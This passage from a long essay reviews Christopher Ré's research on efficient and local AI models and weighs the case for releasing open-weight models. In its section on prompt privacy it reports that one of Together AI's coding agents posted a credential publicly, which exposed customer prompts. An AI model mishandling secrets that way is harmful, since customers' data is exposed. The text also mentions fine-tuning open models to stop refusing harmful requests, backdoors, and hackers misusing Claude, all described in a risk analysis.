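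Recent leading open models have mostly kept attention and reduced the computation it needs. Nanduru (2026), in *Flash-MSA*, lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, MiniMax M3 and LongCat 2.0 as users of sparse attention, which uses a quick first pass to find the parts of the text that matter and makes full comparisons only with those. MiniMax's version selects blocks of 128 tokens. Other open models are hybrids. IBM's Granite 4.0 (2025) includes versions that mix state-space layers with attention, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) mixes attention with a related kind of layer that also has a fixed-size memory. So more than one design works, but all these models still use some attention. According to NVIDIA's *Co-Designing Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-Context Inference* (2026), attention becomes the largest part of the workload when texts reach hundreds of thousands of tokens.

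### Trying many times

A cheap model can also make up for some of its weakness by trying a problem many times. If it solves the problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 2% and k = 100, that chance is 87%.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, including Ré, tested the idea in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each. With 250 attempts, it produced at least one working solution for 56%, while the best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt. Current models do far better, so the result now matters mainly for the method.

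The formula applies to one problem at a time. A model that averages 2% across a benchmark might have a 2% chance of solving each problem, or it might always solve 2% of them and never solve the rest. More attempts help a great deal in the first case and not at all in the second.

Sampling many answers also requires a way to recognize the right one. Software comes with tests that can do this, but many tasks have no such check. On mathematics problems without an automatic checker, choosing the most common answer stopped improving accuracy after a few hundred attempts, even though correct answers kept turning up among the samples. The lab later built Weaver, an answer-checking system, to try to solve this problem.

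### Small models close to home

Spreading the work across computers on ordinary networks is another way to avoid the cost of a large data center. In *How Foundation Models Changed our Work*, Ré reported that Ce Zhang's team had fine-tuned foundation models over slow connections between continents. Fine-tuning takes much less computation than training a model from scratch.

The lab has also studied how much a person's own computer can do. *Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) pairs a small model on a local machine with a large one in the cloud. In the first version, the two models exchanged messages, and only the small one read the document. The small model struggled with long texts and with instructions that had several parts. In the improved version, the large model writes a short program that splits the task into many simple questions about short passages, much as Ask Me Anything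 breaks a task into easier questions. The small model answers them in parallel and drops irrelevant passages. The large model then combines the remaining answers or requests another round.

The table gives average results on questions about financial reports, medical records and scientific papers. The large model was GPT-4o, and the small one was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

| Setup | Accuracy | Cloud cost per question |
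|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 72.4% | $0.233 |
| Small model alone | 44.4% | $0 |
| Simple chat | 63.0% | $0.008 |
| Minions | 70.9% | $0.042 |

These savings are large, but the test covered only questions about long documents. Narayan and colleagues counted local computing as free and did not address privacy. The method makes a leading cloud model cheaper to use, but it still depends on one.

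In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) asked how often a local machine could handle queries on its own. They ran more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion parameters at a time on about a million chat and reasoning queries, and divided each model's accuracy by the power it drew. On this measure, the best local setup improved 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. Better models accounted for a factor of 3.1 and better chips for a factor of 1.7. The share of queries that the best single local model handled rose from 23.2% to 71.3%.

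The headline figure is higher, at 88.7%, but it assumes that each query always goes to the local model that answers it best. Choosing that model is the same problem as recognizing the right answer among many attempts. One of the benchmarks has ten choices per question, and if 20 people guessed at random, at least one would be right 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20). The models do much better than random guessing, but choosing the best one afterward still inflates their score. For chat queries, a local answer counted as a success if a judge model rated it at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model and an easier standard than the best closed models.

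"Local" machines also vary widely. The best local model ran on an Apple desktop with 128 GB of memory. An iPhone 16 Pro could run a model with 4 billion parameters, which got 38% of a smaller test right in its most compressed form and took about 37 seconds per query.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a system that sends easy queries to small local models and hard ones to the cloud. If it chose correctly 80% of the time, it used 64% less energy and cost 59% less than sending everything to a large model. But most of the savings came from using smaller models, which cloud companies can run too. Data-center chips were 1.4 to 7.4 times as efficient as an Apple desktop running the same models. The best results came from a chip made by SambaNova, which Ré co-founded, and two of the paper's authors work at Together AI.

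The main study leaves out long conversations, tool use, long documents, images and work by AI agents. In a small extra test on 245 agent tasks, a local machine nearly matched a cloud server running the same open model, but took more than ten times as long. Local models also failed on 95% of the hardest reasoning problems. The results support local models for everyday questions much more than for long or difficult work.

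### Who can read the prompts

A prompt that never leaves a person's computer can't leak from a company's servers, as prompts sent to Together AI did. In *Security event* (2026), the company told customers that prompts they had submitted in June and July had been exposed. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that the company had saved samples of prompts for testing. One of its AI coding agents then posted a credential for accessing these samples in a public code repository. An outsider downloaded the samples and, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*, tried to use secrets found in them.

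The security firm Dragos sent about two million prompts containing fake passwords to AI services and waited to see whether anyone used them. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that at least three providers showed signs of a leak. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to such providers, removed three.

Open weights let people keep their prompts private by running a model themselves, but using an open model through a hosting company gives no such protection. Some hosts use special hardware meant to prevent them from reading prompts. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, notes that one of the providers OpenRouter removed was apparently a company that offers only this kind of service.

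### When agents write the fast code

Methods like FlashAttention need GPU programs, called kernels, that few people can write well. ThunderKittens, a toolkit from Ré's lab, Hazy Research, makes kernels easier to write by letting programmers work with small blocks of data without managing every detail of the chip. The lab has also brought this approach to Apple and AMD chips, which could make developers less dependent on NVIDIA.

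In *Retire the Abstractions* (August 2026), Sul and Ré predicted that AI agents would replace such tools, including ThunderKittens, "probably next year, or maybe sooner." In 2025, they had needed a layer of helper code and a couple of months of debugging to build a megakernel, a single GPU program that does work usually split among many. In 2026, they worked with agents to build one for a more complicated kind of model without the helper code. Together AI's *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* reports that agent-written code ran a small Llama model 28% faster than the hand-written version, at 2,118 tokens per second compared with 1,649.

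Sul and Ré point out that they are experts working in a field they know well. They still had to tell the agents which designs to use, and they had reference programs to check the results against. A beginner may not know which designs to choose or have such programs. Speed comparisons also need care. In one group of tests in *Ask, Don't Equip*, most of the agent-written code's apparent twofold speed advantage over FlashAttention-4 came from the time it took to start the program.

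If agents do make this expertise cheap, smaller groups will gain something that the largest labs already have. Publishing FlashAttention did the same, since others no longer had to invent it. But the largest labs can use published methods too, and Ré noted in 2023 that every model he was discussing used FlashAttention. If a method halves everyone's costs, a lab with a hundred times a smaller group's budget can still buy a hundred times as much computing.

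Efficiency lowers the price of any given level of ability, which is what matters to most users. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model that uses compressed sparse attention, came out in September 2026. DeepSeek charges as little as $0.003 per million tokens for text the model has already processed. Franzen (2026), reporting on the launch for VentureBeat, found that early outside tests gave stronger support to the claim that the model is good value for money than to any claim that it is the most capable.

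## Should foundation models be open, given the risks?

Ré made his case for open foundation models in several short blog posts, most from the first half of 2023. Each post makes a different claim, and a reader can accept one without accepting the others.

### Gunpowder or plutonium

Ré's observation that rival groups soon match one another's models led him to write in March 2023 that "maybe AI is dangerous like gunpowder and not like nuclear weapons". Governments slow the spread of nuclear weapons partly by restricting plutonium, which is scarce and hard to make. If people all over the world can produce AI from ordinary ingredients, governments have nothing comparable to restrict and will need a different approach. Ré presented the comparison as crude and said in the same post that he hadn't worked out the consequences.

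Ré made the comparison only to say that one familiar kind of control might fail. It doesn't imply that AI is harmless or that governments should leave it alone, since gunpowder kills people and most countries license explosives.

Advanced chips are the obvious candidate for AI's equivalent of plutonium. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, published in July 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei argues that without American chips, China can't build more powerful models than the US because it makes too few chips of its own. He also thinks distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, helps Chinese developers stay within a few months of the leaders. Distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch. If he is right, some of the quick replication that Ré noticed depends on the leaders building the original models first. Anthropic sells closed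 models, so it benefits from this view.

Ré could accept all of that and keep part of his conclusion. Chip controls limit who can train a frontier model, so plutonium is the better comparison for training. Gunpowder is the better comparison for weights that anyone can already download, because running a copy takes far fewer chips than training a model and chip controls therefore do much less to restrict it.

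Ré has written little else about catastrophic risk, regulation or alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend. In a footnote to his November 2024 post *An Unserious Person's Take on Axiomatic Knowledge*, he doubted that someone who knows how to tune a model's training is "obviously the best person to write policy". He had earlier left most ethical questions to the doctors, lawyers and scientists who would use the models.

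### How far behind are open models?

Ré says in *AI's Linux Moment* that he helped create the benchmark HELM to answer this question. Its first version, released in late 2022, scored 30 language models on accuracy, fairness, toxicity and four other measures. When the project began, people asked him "what open source models?", but by January 2023 he could count 15.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. For each open-weight model, he compares the date its weights were released with the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a broad index of ability.

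| Model | Developer's country | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | US | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | US | December 2026 | 175 |

The gap grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, and by then it was 93 days behind. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

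These figures support Ré's claim that others catch up quickly. But the gap at release was about the same in November 2026 as in July 2024, so open models have kept pace with the leaders but still trail them. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the real gap longer.

The lag between open and closed models also varies by task. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking and security skills, scores where closed models stood six to seven months earlier. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, estimates a lag of 4.4 months on long tasks in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), measuring difficulty by how long a person would need. The length of task that closed models can handle has doubled about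 every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5).

Mozilla found that the closed model Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on professional work such as reports and analysis, which means it would win about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. That is a clear advantage, but many customers might give it up for a lower price.

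### What the moats protect

In May 2023, a leaked memo by a Google employee claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out. In a post for Hazy Research (2023), Ré agreed that technical advantages were eroding but thought that large companies' customers, products and resources would continue to protect them. Adding OpenAI's technology to Bing had not won Microsoft Google's users, and Ré wrote that he used ChatGPT regularly but knew few people who searched with Bing.

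Ré's example of the weakness of working alone was DAWNBench, a Stanford contest that measured how quickly and cheaply teams could train a model to a set accuracy. It later became MLPerf, a standard speed test for AI hardware and software. His understanding was that Google was shocked not to win clearly. Google used its own chips, TensorFlow software and models, so it had to be excellent at everything. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others could each concentrate on part of the problem and build on the others' work.

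This story is secondhand, and it is not really about open and closed software, because TensorFlow and its rival PyTorch were both open source. Ré says PyTorch won because its developers listened to researchers. Google has also done well with its own chips since then. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 in October, just behind the leaders.

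The evidence for lasting business advantages is better. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Mozilla attributes this gap to a lack of good deployment tools. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that pushed Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion. Anthropic built that business while open models were only months behind, so customers seem willing to pay a lot for a short lead, or for things other than the model.

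This puts Ré's second claim in tension with his larger hopes. He wrote that power lies with whoever can "deliver the value people want". If he is right, releasing a model's weights may leave much of the power with those who already have it, even though it lowers prices and gives customers more choice.

### Is this like Linux?

In January 2023, Ré compared open AI models with Linux, the free operating system that programmers around the world built together. People dismissed Linux at first, but it now runs most of the internet's servers. He thought AI could attract even more contributors, because far more people are excited about it and because improving data takes less specialized skill than programming an operating system.

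He also expected many models rather than one. Professions would build "AI with your values", and companies would want models trained on private data that they would never give to a shared model. But he called the post "wildly optimistic" and acknowledged that a single company might build a model capable of all economically valuable work.

The comparison is flawed because most developers of open-weight models keep secret the training data that Ré hoped so many people would improve. A programmer who finds a bug in Linux can read the source code, fix the faulty line and share the fix with everyone. A model's weights are more like a compiled program. They are billions of numbers with no record of which documents produced which behavior. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

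Computer scientist James Landay makes a similar objection in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), arguing that science and society need fully open-source models. Researchers need to search the training data to find out whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or had seen it in training.

Ré's side has two good replies. First, people can change a model a great deal without its training data by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on new examples. They did this with the image generator Stable Diffusion, one of his main examples. Second, fully open models exist. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Pythia, OLMo, SmolLM and Marin, and Mozilla describes a Swiss national model whose makers released its weights, data and training code. These models are much closer to Linux, but none is near the top of Raschka's comparison.

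In April 2023, Ré's lab joined Together, another Stanford group and several partners in publishing RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's LLaMA. Meta had described its data but not released it. RedPajama contained about 1.2 trillion tokens from web pages, computer code, Wikipedia, scientific papers and books. Weeks later, Ré was delighted that other groups were already training models on it.

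Many of RedPajama's books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that became unavailable through its usual host in 2023 after copyright complaints. Authors later sued Databricks over a model that its subsidiary MosaicML had trained partly on RedPajama's books. Publishing a dataset benefits the public by letting outsiders find such problems, but it is expensive for the publisher. A developer that keeps its data secret is harder to sue, so copyright law now discourages the openness that the Linux comparison depends on.

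### What an open model adds to the danger

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, close accounts and quickly strengthen safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model can do none of this for copies on other people's machines. Anyone with modest skills can also fine-tune an open-weight model to stop refusing harmful requests. This is a direct problem for Ré's third claim, because people who are free to give a model their own values can also remove the values its developer gave it.

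Ré's defenders can ask how much openness adds to the risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed that anyone who warns of a danger should estimate its marginal risk, which is the harm an open model adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible. To assess phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords, an analyst would first ask how many such emails criminals already send and how well spam filters stop them. She would then look for evidence that open models make the attacks worse, and ask whether better filters could cope. An open model that writes good phishing emails adds little harm if filters catch most of them.

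OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, OpenAI's closed model, and was at most slightly better at biology than existing open models. That was a sensible reason to release gpt-oss, though OpenAI was judging its own product, and open models have become much more capable since.

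Criminals and spies misuse closed models too. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers, who it believed worked for the Chinese state, had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organizations. Keeping the weights private did not prevent the attacks, but it did allow Anthropic to detect them and ban the hackers' accounts. Nobody could have done that if the hackers had run an open model on their own computers. A fair estimate of the marginal risk of open models therefore has to count this loss of supervision as well as any ability the models add for attackers.

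The baseline for measuring marginal risk also changes with each release. Each new open model may be only slightly more dangerous than the one before, so its marginal risk looks small even as the total danger grows.

A delay of six or seven months between closed and open models can give defenders time to find and repair software flaws with the closed models before attackers can run an equally good model unsupervised. The same delay would help much less in biology. Amodei argues that a capable enough model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years.

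Evo, a DNA model that Ré's lab helped build, shows how one open project handled that risk. It grew out of the lab's HyenaDNA, which applied the Hyena design to very long genetic sequences. Ré suggested DNA partly because a colleague, Gill Bejerano, had told him that biological knowledge is as vast as the Pacific but only three meters deep. Ré thought foundation models might suit such a field because they contain a little information about a great many things. Eric Nguyen and Michael Poli trained HyenaDNA, and the lab then worked on Evo with Brian Hie and others at the Arc Institute, a research organization in California.

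Evo's developers released the weights but left viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all plants and animals) out of the training data. This removed every virus that infects people but kept those that infect bacteria. The team wanted to make the model less useful to anyone trying to design a dangerous virus. Leaving data out is only a partial safeguard in an open model, because other people can train it further. Ré's collaborators evidently thought it prudent for an open project to hold something back, but his post about the project doesn't discuss the decision, so it is weaker evidence of his own views.

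### The July 2026 letter

These arguments became a public dispute in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. It performed nearly as well as the best American models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports, and some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, a group of 25 organizations published a letter urging the government not to restrict open weights. The original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), opens with the history of open-source software, much as Ré had done three years earlier. It admits that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but argues that defenders need capable models too and that outsiders can find flaws in models they can examine.

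Neither Together AI nor SambaNova was among the first 25 signatories, but both appear in the list of more than 200 in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), along with OpenAI and Google. Snorkel AI is not on that list. The letter names only organizations, so it doesn't show whether Ré supports it. Many signatories had commercial reasons to sign. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Together AI was promoting open models to businesses that month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open-weight AI models drive shift to data control* (2026).

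Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In his statement, Amodei denied ever wanting a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop criminals or foreign armies. He wanted chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He mainly disagreed with the letter's claim that openness helps defenders. He thought the opposite was at least as likely and wanted tests to settle it.

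Critics suspected self-interest. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) cites David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, among those who warned that safety rules could protect the largest companies by making it harder for others to release models. That is a danger if the tests are expensive. Amodei's proposal would exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities, but a small group that trained a very capable open model would still have to pass the tests.

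Open weights can't be recalled, so testing them before release, while the developer can still change its mind, makes more sense than either side's slogans. It would also answer part of Ré's worry about controlling something that anyone can make. A government can test the models developers publish even if it can't control who knows how to make them, though Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to work.

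In March 2025, Ré used Hazy Research's X account to announce an essay called *The Great American AI Race*. He called for a joint effort by universities, industry and the US government, and described himself as "a mega bull on the US and open source AI".

Those two enthusiasms currently conflict. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on the request-routing service OpenRouter had open weights, and seven of those eight came from China. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser to the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". A downloaded model keeps working whatever its maker or a government decides, but it soon falls behind newer models, and the next version may not be open.

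Without the training data, they also can't easily check whether a developer, American or otherwise, has built in a political slant or a hidden weakness. By September, the US government had decided against a ban, according to Mozilla. Amazon's release of Ergo on December 1 gave Americans a stronger domestic open-weight model, about three months behind the best Chinese one.
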